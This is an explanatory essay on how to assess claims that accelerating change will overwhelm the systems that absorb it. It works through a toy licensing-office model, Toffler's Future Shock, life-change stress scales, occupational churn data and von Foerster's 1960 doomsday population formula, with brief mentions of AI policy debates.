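# How to judge arguments that change will become too fast to absorb

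## What these arguments claim and how they are built

A threshold-by-rate argument is an argument that some change people or nature have coped with so far is speeding up and will soon be too fast for them, after which something breaks. The name is not standard. Such arguments appear in demography, ecology, sociology and, lately, debates about artificial intelligence, and each field has its own words for them.

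The English economist Thomas Malthus, in *Essay on Population* (1798), applied this argument to food. He argued that population grows by multiplication and the harvest only by addition, so hunger must constantly hold numbers down. The American writer Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), applied it to social change, which he expected to outrun "the limited pace of human response". Climate scientists apply it to living things and ocean currents. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) cites reports of a climate that shifts too fast for animals and plants to migrate or adapt. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies it to AI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that systems that help to build their own successors could outrun our ability to understand and control them.

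### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. A change arrives at some rate, and that rate is rising.
2. Something deals with the change at a limited rate. This is the absorber, and it might be farmland, a hospital, a labour market or a regulator.
3. The rate of arrival will overtake the absorption rate.
4. A backlog then builds up, of change that has arrived and that the absorber has not yet dealt with. It will outgrow the buffer, which is the largest backlog the system can carry.
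5. The system then fails, and it does not recover.

A critic can deny any one of these premises without denying the others, except that the third depends on the first two and usually fails if they do. It helps to know which premise a critic is denying, because each needs different evidence.

Perhaps the change is not speeding up. An essay also titled *Future Shock* (1971), which survives among the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, took this line against the popular view. Technology had transformed daily life between 1890 and 1920, it argued, and had done so much more slowly in the thirty years before 1971. (The converse also happens. Arrivals can stay flat while the absorber shrinks, and the trouble comes anyway.)

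Forecasters may also underestimate how well people can absorb change. In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a reviewer looking back at Toffler's book after 45 years judged people more adaptable than Toffler had expected. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and the reviewer allowed that one could argue it either way.

Arrivals may also never overtake absorption, even when they grow fast. This can happen because the absorber grows too, or because the change has to pass through the absorber to take effect. An absorber of the second sort is rate-limiting, meaning that its slowness slows the change and no dangerous backlog forms. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to send regulators far more candidate drugs than they can handle, when approval already takes seven or eight years. Drugs awaiting approval are not yet in general use, so he fears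 lost benefit. He has the opposite worry about AI models, which reach the public without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and he puts early policy moves at least a year behind the technology. Whether a dangerous backlog can form therefore depends largely on whether the change can get around its absorber.

Even when changes arrive faster than a system can absorb them, the system may still cope if the excess is brief. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on systems that pass a critical level and return unharmed because they stay past it only briefly compared with their response time.

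A system that fails may recover. Wieczorek and his co-authors describe models in which the system loses its stable state, moves far from it and then returns. Even Malthus's grim forecast was of a cycle rather than a collapse. Hardship makes labour cheap, cheap labour leads farmers to cultivate more land, and the food supply catches up with the population before the cycle repeats.

### An office with a storage room

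In an invented example, a licensing office receives 80 applications in week 0, and the number rises by 5% a week, so week *n* brings 80 × 1.05ⁿ. The staff can process 100 a week. Unprocessed applications go into a storage room that holds 500 files.

For the first weeks nothing happens, and the staff even have time to spare. Then week 5 brings 102 applications.

| Week | Applications that week | Files in storage at the end of it |
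|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 102 | 2 |
| 8 | 118 | 40 |
| 12 | 144 | 175 |
| 15 | 166 | 351 |
| 17 | 183 | 509 (overflow) |

The room overflows in week 17, twelve weeks after arrivals first passed capacity. More than half of the files arrived in the last four weeks, so anyone who checked in week 12 would have seen a room about a third full and might well have been reassured. Doubling the room's space to 1,000 files delays the overflow by only five weeks, to week 22.

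The office may also grow. If it adds capacity at 5% a week, arrivals stay at four-fifths of capacity and the storage room stays empty, even though applications keep growing exponentially. If it adds capacity at 3% a week, arrivals pass capacity once 80 × 1.05ⁿ exceeds 100 × 1.03ⁿ. This happens at *n* ≈ 11.6, so week 12 is the first week in which arrivals exceed capacity, and the room overflows in week 27. A forecaster who measured the applications perfectly but misjudged the office's growth rate by two percentage points would be wrong about whether there will be a crisis at all. Forecasters tend to give much more attention to how fast the change grows than to how fast the capacity to absorb it grows.

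Timing matters too. Meadows, Randers and Meadows, known for the *Limits to Growth* study of a finite planet, name three causes of every overshoot: rapid change, a limit, and a delay or mistake in the response. The five premises state the first two, and the delay is implicit in the absorption rate. If new clerks need eight weeks of training, a manager who hires in week 5, when arrivals first exceed capacity, has them working in week 13, with 175 files waiting. A manager who waits until the room holds more than 100 files hires in week 11 and has the clerks working in week 19, two weeks too late.

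A full storage room does not necessarily ruin the office, which could turn people away for a month and then recover. Failure lasts only if the overflow damages the absorber, so anyone who predicts permanent failure needs to explain how that would happen. Suppose that once files pile up in the corridor, staff lose a fifth of their week to searching for them and answering complaints, so they process 80 applications where they used to process 100. Even if arrivals then dropped back to 90, which the office once handled easily, the pile would keep growing.

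### Level thresholds and rate thresholds

The word "threshold" can mean two things. A level threshold is an amount of something beyond which a system fails, however slowly that amount builds up. A rate threshold, or critical rate, is a speed of change beyond which a system fails, even if the same total change would do no harm at a slower speed.

Coral reefs are the usual example of a tipping point defined by a level, in this case a temperature, rather than by a speed. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put the tipping point of warm-water reefs between 1 and 1.5°C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. They put current warming at about 1.35°C, which is above the central estimate but still within the range, so on these figures the reefs have probably passed the tipping point, though not certainly.

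The office has a rate threshold. It can process 3,000 applications that arrive over thirty weeks, at 100 a week, but if the same number arrive over ten weeks, 200 files go into storage each week and the room overflows in week 3. Wieczorek and colleagues mention a natural example in nerve cells. Some fire once an applied voltage passes a certain level, but others fire only when the voltage rises quickly, and a slow rise to even a very high voltage doesn't trigger them.

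The difference between rate and level thresholds matters most to people who want to slow a change down. Slowing a change can keep it from ever crossing a rate threshold, but it only delays the crossing of a level threshold, unless the change also stops short of the limit or people use the extra time to raise it. Real cases involve both. Global Tipping Points (2025), a synthesis by 160 researchers, urges governments to limit both how far warming overshoots 1.5°C and how long it stays above that level, which makes sense only if time matters even when the limit is a temperature.

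### Three ways to grow

People often say "it is growing exponentially" when they mean only that it is growing fast. The exact meaning matters because three common curves can look alike for years before they diverge.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The office's applications, growing at 5% a week, double about every 14 weeks. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, as when a product spreads until nearly everyone who wants one has it. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 8 years, the next 4, the next 2 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so the pattern must break before that date, but the formula doesn't show what will break it or when.

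Here are the three, each starting at 100 and each reaching 200 in year 8. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 400.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 146 | 141 | 133 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 254 | 283 | 400 |
| 14 | 278 | 336 | 800 |
| 16 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

Up to year 8, the curves in the table differ by at most 13 points, a gap that noisy data would easily hide. An absorber that can handle 350 a year reaches its limit before year 12 on the hyperbolic curve, in year 15 on the exponential curve, and after year 16 on the logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 400. If that ceiling were 350 or lower, the absorber would never reach its limit there.

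### Verdicts on past claims

People have made such arguments for two centuries, so we can consult the record. We need four verdicts to judge it, and the office can illustrate all four.

The claim *came true* if the predicted failure happened for roughly the predicted reason, as when the room overflowed in week 17 because applications came in faster than the staff could handle them. It was a *false alarm* if the failure would not have happened even if nobody had acted on the warning, for example because applications settled at 95 a week. It was an *averted failure* if people prevented the failure by acting on the warning, as when the manager read the forecast and hired in time. It is *undecided* if the date has not come yet, or if we cannot tell from the evidence whether it was a false alarm or an averted failure.

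False alarms and averted failures look the same from outside, because in both somebody predicted a disaster that didn't happen. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, notes that Merton counted public predictions among the sources of unexpected results. This problem may soon arise with AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. If governments adopt them and no catastrophe follows, people will argue about whether the limits prevented one.

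If the manager never saw the forecast and hired more clerks only because the queue was annoying people, the forecast was a false alarm under these definitions, even though somebody acted. The forecaster mistakenly left out the office's ordinary response to a queue. Readers therefore need to check case by case, using dates and documents where they exist, whether people responded to the warning or to the pressure itself.

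### Two replies that settle nothing

The stock reply to these arguments is that change has always been absorbed before, but past success is weak evidence unless it includes periods of real strain. At the end of week 4, the office has a perfect record both in the version where applications level off at 95 and in the version where the room overflows thirteen weeks later, so nobody can use the record to tell which version they are in. If applications had once jumped by half and the office had doubled its staff in a month, the record would be good evidence of how fast the office can grow.

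"Nothing can grow forever" is true, but it isn't decisive either, because what matters is where the growth stops. If applications level off at 110 a week, the storage room still overflows in week 56, because only 100 a week can be handled. A ceiling on growth prevents the overload only if it lies below what the absorber can handle, or if the excess ends before the buffer is full. The failure may also be what stops the growth. Meadows and her co-authors describe overshoot as growth that passes a limit and causes stresses, which then bring the growth to a halt.

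### The order of the checks

The first step in judging a threshold-by-rate argument is to get a version that could turn out false, one that names the change, what must absorb it, a recognisable failure and a date. Without that version, the later steps are wasted effort. The second step is to check whether the trend in the change can reasonably be extrapolated and how fast the absorber can itself grow. If change still looks likely to arrive faster than it can be absorbed, the remaining questions are whether speed alone can cause the failure or only the total amount of change can, whether the threshold exists, and whether anyone can locate it before crossing it.

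History comes after these questions because it is hard to interpret without them. Cases in which a limit did give way show what a correct warning looks like, but the wider record is usable only after someone has separated averted failures from false alarms. The forecasts about AI come last because there are no outcomes yet to check them against. One forecast, that AI research will speed itself up, is about the rate at which change arrives. The other, that society and safety work cannot keep pace, is mostly about the absorbers.

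## State the claim so that it could turn out false

Two writers looking back at *Future Shock* disagreed about whether its forecast had come true. Colvin (2017), in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, thought that future shock had arrived and had arguably become the strongest force in society. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, thought that the exact opposite had happened. Both knew how the intervening decades had gone, so they probably disagreed because the forecast did not specify what would prove it wrong.

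A forecaster can settle that in advance by writing down five things.

1. The quantity that is changing, and the unit in which to count it.
2. The absorber.
3. The sign of failure, which should be something people can recognise and which should have few other causes.
4. The date by which the failure is due, or the rate of change that will bring it on.
5. The observation that would count against the claim.

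For the licensing office, the five items might be applications per week, the clerks, more than 500 files in the storage room, the end of week 20, and a room that still has space on that date. Someone who says only that the office is drowning in paper may be right, but has given no way to check. The last item is included, though it seems to follow from the first four, because people who can't fill it in have usually left one of the others vague.

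### Future shock, item by item

Toffler conceded that there is "no absolute way to measure change" and proposed a substitute, which he called transience: the rate at which a person's ties to things, places, people, organisations and ideas turn over. This is a reasonable measure, since anyone can count how often people move house or change jobs, and he did. But most of his figures for acceleration measure other things. He cited the number of cities with more than a million people (4 in 1850, 141 in 1960), the top speed of vehicles, the number of new books, and the time a new appliance took to reach peak production, which fell from 34 years for a group introduced before 1920 to 8 years for a group introduced between 1939 and 1959. All of these sped up, but none of them measures how often a person's ties turn over.

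His evidence was thin where he used his own unit. He reported that one American in five had changed address in each year since 1948, a high rate that was not rising. The average time that workers had held their current job had fallen from 4.6 years to 4.2, but that compares two surveys only three years apart. He added that it "makes little difference" whether measured job turnover is rising, because the figures leave out transfers within a company. He was right about the omission, but a forecaster who is ready to drop a measure if it contradicts him has not committed himself to it.

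Toffler thought the human body and mind can absorb only so much change. He believed this limit could be discovered but never put a number on it. His signs that people had passed it included anxiety, senseless violence, hostility to authority, physical illness, depression, apathy, drug use, mysticism and political nostalgia. A rich country has some of all these in any decade, however fast it is changing. Contentment wasn't evidence against him either, because one of his types of victim, the Denier, believes that nothing much has changed, and under his theory that belief is a symptom.

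The date was loose as well. Toffler wrote that millions of people would collide with the future in the "three short decades" before the twenty-first century, but he also wrote that large numbers were already sick in 1970, and in 2017 Colvin was announcing that the collision had arrived. A prediction is hard to test if its deadline can slip by almost half a century. Toffler did tell his readers to imagine "probably" in front of every "will", and he thought a theory could be useful without being right. That is a defensible way to write a book meant to stir people up, but it means nobody can check afterwards whether the predictions were right.

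In threshold-by-rate arguments, it is common for the unit to shift, for any distress to count as the predicted failure, and for the date to move. These arguments leave the fifth item, counter-evidence, blank. Toffler did come across one candidate. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had described how the people of Manus, an island near New Guinea, went from a stone-age to a modern way of life within a generation. Toffler replied that generalising from one small island was dangerous. That may be true, but he didn't say what better counter-evidence would look like.

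### What the life-change scale measures

Toffler's best evidence that change itself can do harm came from medicine. In 1967 the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published a list of 43 events, each with a score. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes how Holmes and Rahe got the scores. They asked 394 people how much readjustment each event requires, whether or not it is welcome, relative to marriage, which was fixed at 500. They then averaged the answers and divided by ten. The death of a spouse scored 100, marriage 50 and a holiday 13. A person's total for the past year is the sum of the scores for the events they experienced. Rahe found that people with about 150 points tended to stay healthy over the next year, while those who fell ill had typically scored above 300.

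The scale suited Toffler because it counts pleasant changes along with unpleasant ones. He also reported a test of it on about 3,000 sailors aboard three American cruisers. The 10 percent of men with the highest scores later had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent with the lowest.

The scale is a weak predictor for any one person, even though that result sounds strong. Simply Psychology's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)* summarises results that Rahe published in 1970 for 2,500 sailors, very probably from the same voyages. It gives the correlation between life-change score and illness as 0.0118, apparently a misprint for 0.118. Squaring 0.118 gives 0.014, so the scores accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in illness among the men. Both findings can be true. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom tenths differ on average by about 3.5 standard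 deviations (the usual measure of spread). Multiplying that by 0.118 gives an expected difference in illness of about 0.4 of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of illness was about as large as the average, which is plausible when most men are rarely ill and a few are ill often, the top tenth would have about one and a half times as much illness as the bottom tenth. Such scores could help a navy plan its sick bays, even though a sailor could learn little from his own. Other studies found a somewhat stronger link, though Wallace and colleagues cite a review that put the ceiling at 9% of the variation.

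Most of the harm from stressful life events does not seem to come from change itself. Cohen, Murphy and Prather (2019), in *Ten Surprising Facts About Stressful Life Events and Disease Risk*, report that adding up the readjustment scores predicts health no better than counting the events, and that welcome events such as marriages and holidays add nothing to the prediction. *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* also notes that some of the most damaging events, such as betrayal by someone close, bring no immediate practical change.

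Wallace and colleagues describe a contrary result from Scully and co-workers, who found that the full list of events explained more of people's stress symptoms than the undesirable events alone. But the full list also contains neutral items, so the study doesn't show that desirable events make people ill.

Bad events raise the risk of illness. In an experiment that Cohen and colleagues describe, researchers gave a cold virus to 276 healthy volunteers. Of the 75 who had been living with a stressful event for a month or more, 49% developed a cold, compared with 36% of the rest. But most people cope even with the death of a spouse, the heaviest item on the scale. Among people widowed in later life, 13% became depressed after the loss, and 68% showed little or no depression over six years.

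Even with a perfect scale, Toffler would have needed evidence that the average score was rising from decade to decade, and he gave none. Holmes and Rahe had only compared people with one another over the same short period. There is no obvious reason why faster technology should raise the average, and better medicine would tend to lower it by making early widowhood rarer.

### Ogburn and Keynes

Toffler built on the idea of cultural lag, which the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn observed that tools and machines tend to change before laws and customs do, causing friction until the laws and customs adjust. His best-known example is the industrial accident. Factory machinery injured growing numbers of American workers in the nineteenth century, while courts kept applying liability rules from the age of small workshops. Most states passed compensation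 laws only in the 1910s. Someone has to judge when the old rules stopped fitting, but after that people can measure the lag in years and use dates to argue about it. Such a lag can also stay the same length indefinitely or shrink to nothing. Toffler needed it to keep growing, and he moved the idea from laws to people's nerves, which don't leave a dated record the way laws do.

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes described technological unemployment in terms that can be checked against records. He attributed it to labour-saving methods "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". That gives two rates in the same unit, jobs lost per year and jobs created per year. The absorber is whoever creates the new jobs, and the sign of failure is lasting unemployment. Keynes expected the gap to be temporary, and thought a fifteen-hour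 working week might be enough within a hundred years.

Unemployment has other causes. It soared soon after he wrote, mainly because spending collapsed, so a high figure proves little unless jobs are disappearing where employers are adopting the new methods. A low figure over a long period is more informative. In 1964 President Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the wave of job losses it expected. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, note that the wave never came and that a substantially larger share of the population has a job now than in 1964. Part of that rise comes from women moving into paid work, but employers had to find work for them too.

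### Occupational churn since 1880

Job data can also be used to test whether change has been speeding up. For each of 20 broad occupational groups, Deming and colleagues measured how much its share of all American jobs differed between the start and end of a decade, whether it rose or fell. They added these differences together to get the decade's churn. Between 2012 and 2022, sales work fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of jobs, which adds 1.7 points, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Every shift counts twice, once in the group that shrinks and once in the group that grows, so a churn of 10 points means that a net 5% of jobs changed group.

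By this measure, the most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. The calmest period on record was 1990 to 2017. The period from 1880 to 1900 was also more turbulent than any decade of the computer age, but the economists had no data for 1890 and had to treat those twenty years as one interval, which may exaggerate the pace.

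When Toffler published in 1970, Americans had just lived through the fastest three decades of occupational change they had known. His impression was probably sound, but he expected the trend to continue, and occupational change slowed instead.

An earlier study, ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017) by Robert Atkinson and John Wu, also found the slowdown. It covers 1850 to 2015 and puts occupational churn at a historic low. Atkinson and Wu measured churn by adding up the growth and shrinkage of every occupational category, decade by decade, according to Quartz's *Robots aren't killing jobs fast enough and we should be worried*. A sceptic might have discounted their finding because they wanted more disruption and ITIF is a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation. The finding is more credible now that Deming, Ong and Summers, who think AI could prove as disruptive as steam power or electricity,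 have found much the same.

Public alarm was a poor guide to the pace of change. During the calm 2010s, a widely cited study by Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could soon take over nearly half of American jobs.

The choice of unit can still mislead. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment to 5.7% between 2013 and 2023, a drop of about a quarter. Farming's share used to fall by 20 to 25% a decade, so someone could truthfully say that shop work is disappearing as fast as farm work did. But in percentage points the change is less than half as large, because retail lost 1.8 points and farming lost about 4 in a typical decade. The percentage drop matters more to a shop assistant, while the points matter more to anyone asking how many people the rest of the economy must take in.

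Churn also misses some job losses. Because the shares always add up to 100%, an economy that lost a tenth of its jobs evenly across all occupations would show no churn, so testing Keynes's claim requires employment figures as well. Even when total churn is low, some workers may be harmed. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, matched patents to occupations from 1850 to 2010 and found that innovation was mostly associated with worse pay and employment for workers already in the related occupations. Losses can also be local, as they were in the American towns most exposed to Chinese imports.

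*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the study, notes that the latest four years look more disruptive than any since the 1970s, but that it is too early to separate the effects of AI from those of COVID. Short periods also include swings that later reverse. Food-service employment, for example, plunged in 2020 and had partly recovered by 2024. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, left open whether the faster pace would last, and data that stop in early 2024 can't settle much about present AI adoption. If churn stays high for a full decade, the long slowdown will be over, but a forecast of faster change in the years before 2000 would still have been wrong.

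### Rosa's defence and Wajcman's objection

Job titles may be the wrong thing to count. A nurse can keep the same occupation for forty years while nearly everything she needs to know to do it changes. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (2013), offers the most careful defence of the view that modern life is speeding up. He separates three things that Toffler ran together: technology gets faster; social change gets faster, by which Rosa means that past experience goes out of date sooner as a guide to the future; and people try to fit more into each day.

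This helps explain why people with many time-saving devices feel short of time. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter, but people write four times as many emails as they did letters, they spend twice as long on correspondence. Rosa also proposes a rough scale for social change, in which family and working arrangements once outlasted several generations, then changed about once a generation, and now change within a lifetime. He worries less about the strain on people's nerves than about institutions falling out of step with each other, such as parliaments that deliberate more slowly than markets move.

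Rosa's version has clearer parts than Toffler's, and one could look for each separately. The shelf life of experience is still very hard to measure, though. People have counted some of the things his scale covers, such as occupations, and for those the American record after 1970 doesn't show the steady acceleration he describes.

Judy Wajcman, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, challenges the evidence that most readers find convincing, the feeling of being rushed. In *Pressed for Time* (2015) she argues that theorists of acceleration overstate the role of technology and rely on too little evidence. Diary studies, in which people record how they spend each day, don't show the general decline in free time that people's complaints suggest. The hurry is concentrated in certain households, especially those where both parents have jobs or one parent is raising children alone, and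 mothers feel it most. Much of it comes from combining paid work with childcare. Phones and email sometimes add to the pressure, but they also help these families organise their days.

Her objection explains why the sign required by the third item on the list should have few other causes. A survey in which more people say they feel rushed would fit Rosa's account and hers equally well. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether people with the newest devices but no children feel as rushed as parents do. Her evidence doesn't address Rosa's worry about whether institutions, rather than individuals, can absorb change.

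### A version that can be marked

Toffler supplied most of what a testable claim needs, and somebody in 1970 could have written one from his own materials.

| | Toffler in 1970 | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Change in general, or transience | How often American adults change home, employer and broad occupation |
| Absorber | The human "biosystem" | Adults' ability to adjust without falling ill |
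| Sign of failure | Almost any distress, or its denial | More illness, by definitions fixed in 1970, and most among people with the most changes, welcome ones included |
| Date | Already, or by 2000 | By 2000 |
| Counts against it | Nothing stated | Turnover no higher than in the 1960s, or illness that follows bad events rather than change |

Both parts of this version fail. Occupations changed more slowly after 1970 than in the thirty years before. Americans also moved house less. Toffler's figure was one in five a year, but the Census Bureau found that about 16% moved in the year to March 2000 and fewer than 10% in the year to March 2019. Only job tenure changed in the direction he expected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median time with an employer at 3.5 years in 2000, shorter than the 4.2 years he quoted, although the survey question had changed in between and the median was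 back up to 4.6 years by 2012. Illness follows bad events, and welcome changes seem to do no harm.

This version of the claim was therefore a false alarm rather than an averted failure. Millions of people bought the book, but nobody has shown that they stayed put because of it. Turnover never doubled, so we still don't know what would have happened if it had.

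## Test whether the trend can bear the extrapolation

A forecast can name its unit and its date and still extrapolate a trend that won't continue. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), the best-known example, fitted a formula to almost two thousand years of world population and calculated that the number of people would become infinite around Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as before. The population that autumn was about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), and dozens of countries were worried about having too few births.

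The formula matched the estimates available at the time and then stayed within about 12% of the actual figures for another forty years. Few extrapolated trends have as good a record. It still failed, so it is useful to ask how, and how early, anyone could have known that it would.

### A growth rate that rises with population

A population's growth rate is its births minus its deaths, per person per year. If that rate is a constant *a*, then d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, and the population *N* grows exponentially. Biologists often let the rate fall as the population grows, because its members compete for food, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. This gives the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors instead let the rate rise with the population. They argued that humans can talk to each other and pool what they know, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. Hart (2026)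 draws the same distinction in *News just in*, noting that people can think and bacteria can't.

They therefore let the growth rate *a* rise with population *N*, as *a* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1/*k*), where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to estimate from the data.

1. Growth per year is the rate times the population: d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1 + 1/*k*).
2. Collecting the *N*s on one side gives *N*^(−1 − 1/*k*) d*N* = *a*₀ d*t*.
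3. Integrating both sides gives *k* × *N*^(−1/*k*) = *a*₀(*t*₀ − *t*), where *t*₀ is the constant of integration.
4. Solving for *N* gives *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, where *K* = (*k*/*a*₀)^*k*.

The bracket *t*₀ − *t* is the time left until *t*₀. As it shrinks to zero, *N* goes to infinity. With *k* = 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

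Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the population, however small, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. That assumption alone guarantees a doomsday, and the population data only determine the year.

### The fit and the outcome

The authors fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and *k* = 0.990. The fitted curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The year 1990 is 36.87 years before *t*₀. Raising 36.87 to the power 0.990 gives 35.6, and dividing 179 billion by 35.6 gives a population of 5.0 billion.

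| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, about halfway to the date. It fell below the prediction at around that time, and the gap then grew quickly.

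The paper also makes an error in its doubling times, though this doesn't affect the doomsday date. In its formula, the doubling time is the number of years left until that date multiplied by (1 − 2^(−1/*k*)). With *k* = 0.990 this coefficient is 0.503, but the paper prints 0.445, so the doubling time in 1960 should be 34 years, not 30. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives later doubling times of about five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025, which are roughly right with either coefficient.

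The forecast's 5.5-year margin allows a date as late as the middle of 2032, but we can already test it. Even with *t*₀ that late, the formula gives about 33 billion people now, four times the real number.

The formula did well at first because death rates fell. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) recounts that medicine, sanitation and food supplies had improved in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, so growth sped up much as the formula required. Then parents began to have fewer children. The world's birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families.

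### How seriously the authors meant it

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. It agrees with the fit, because 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November, but a margin of error eleven years wide is too large to support a specific day. The press mostly took the date seriously. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) repeats the opening of the *New York Times* report, in which a physicist "has put a definite date on Doomsday". TIME called his equations "earnest and scholarly".

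The argument behind the joke was serious. The authors thought that technology would keep feeding everyone, unlike the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who eight years later forecast famine. They worried about room, writing that our descendants "will be squeezed to death". They wanted governments to hold population steady with a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. They listed measures others had proposed, such as heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned emigration into space, adding that the travellers must not get a permit to come back. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way to make people control population before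 the planet's limits did.

So the paper was a conditional warning, and the birth rate has since halved, as its authors wished. That doesn't mean the warning prevented the outcome it described. Some governments did adopt policies to limit births, but Cohen attributes the fall to people choosing smaller families, which they can do without having heard of any formula.

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* describes a rich and at times petty debate, in which the demographer Ansley Coale was among those who wrote to *Science*. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, summarise the complaints that the prediction was outlandish, the equation was suspiciously simple, and there was no demographic model behind it. The authors replied in 1962 with "'Projections'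 versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction is fair, since a projection describes what follows if a trend continues and a forecast adds that it will continue. But a projection is only worth acting on if there is some reason to expect the trend to last.

Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists later contributions to the debate, including James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The second title was correct, since the formula gives 4.7 billion people for 1987 and the world had 5 billion. But the trend had already broken by then, as a simple hand calculation would have shown.

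### Plot one over the population

When *k* is close to 1, plotting 1/*N* instead of *N* turns the formula into a straight line that slopes down to zero at *t*₀. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) says that physicists routinely use such plots but that he knows of no demographic paper with one. The plot is a good test because people are much better at seeing whether a line is straight than at telling one steep curve from another.

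Round numbers are enough to estimate when 1/*N* reaches zero. The world had 2 billion people in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960. With *N* in billions, 1/*N* fell from one half to one third, a drop of one sixth in 33 years. It had two sixths left to fall before reaching zero, which at the same pace would take 66 more years. That gives 2026, the same year as the paper's least-squares fit to 24 estimates.

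The table repeats the calculation for each new billion. The dates up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette, and the last two come from the UN.

| Population reached | Years for the last billion | Average growth per year | Year in which 1/*N* would reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 1927 | 123 | 0.6% | 2050 |
| 3 billion, 1960 | 33 | 1.2% | 2026 |
| 4 billion, 1974 | 14 | 2.1% | 2016 |
| 5 billion, 1987 | 13 | 1.7% | 2039 |
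| 6 billion, 1999 | 12 | 1.5% | 2059 |
| 7 billion, 2011 | 12 | 1.3% | 2083 |
| 8 billion, 2022 | 11 | 1.2% | 2099 |

Up to 1974, the predicted date of doomsday kept moving earlier. After that, doomsday receded by more than a year for every year that passed, so the extrapolation did not set a real deadline.

The growth rate shows the same thing. It peaked between 1960 and 1974 and has fallen ever since, while the formula needed it to keep rising, to 2.7% by 1990 and 3.7% by 2000. The total population was a much worse guide, because it had run ahead of the formula in the fast years and the formula took two decades to catch up. The second column, the time taken to add a billion, was the worst guide. That time never lengthened, so someone who quoted only those figures could still have believed in 2022 that population growth was accelerating. But growth has to be measured against the total, and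 each billion was a smaller share of the total than the last one.

### Later dates from better data

Johansen and Sornette revisited the problem with figures up to 1998 and moved the date to 2052, give or take 10 years. They took the date as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, not of an infinite population, and thought the slowdown since 1970 meant that the change had already begun.

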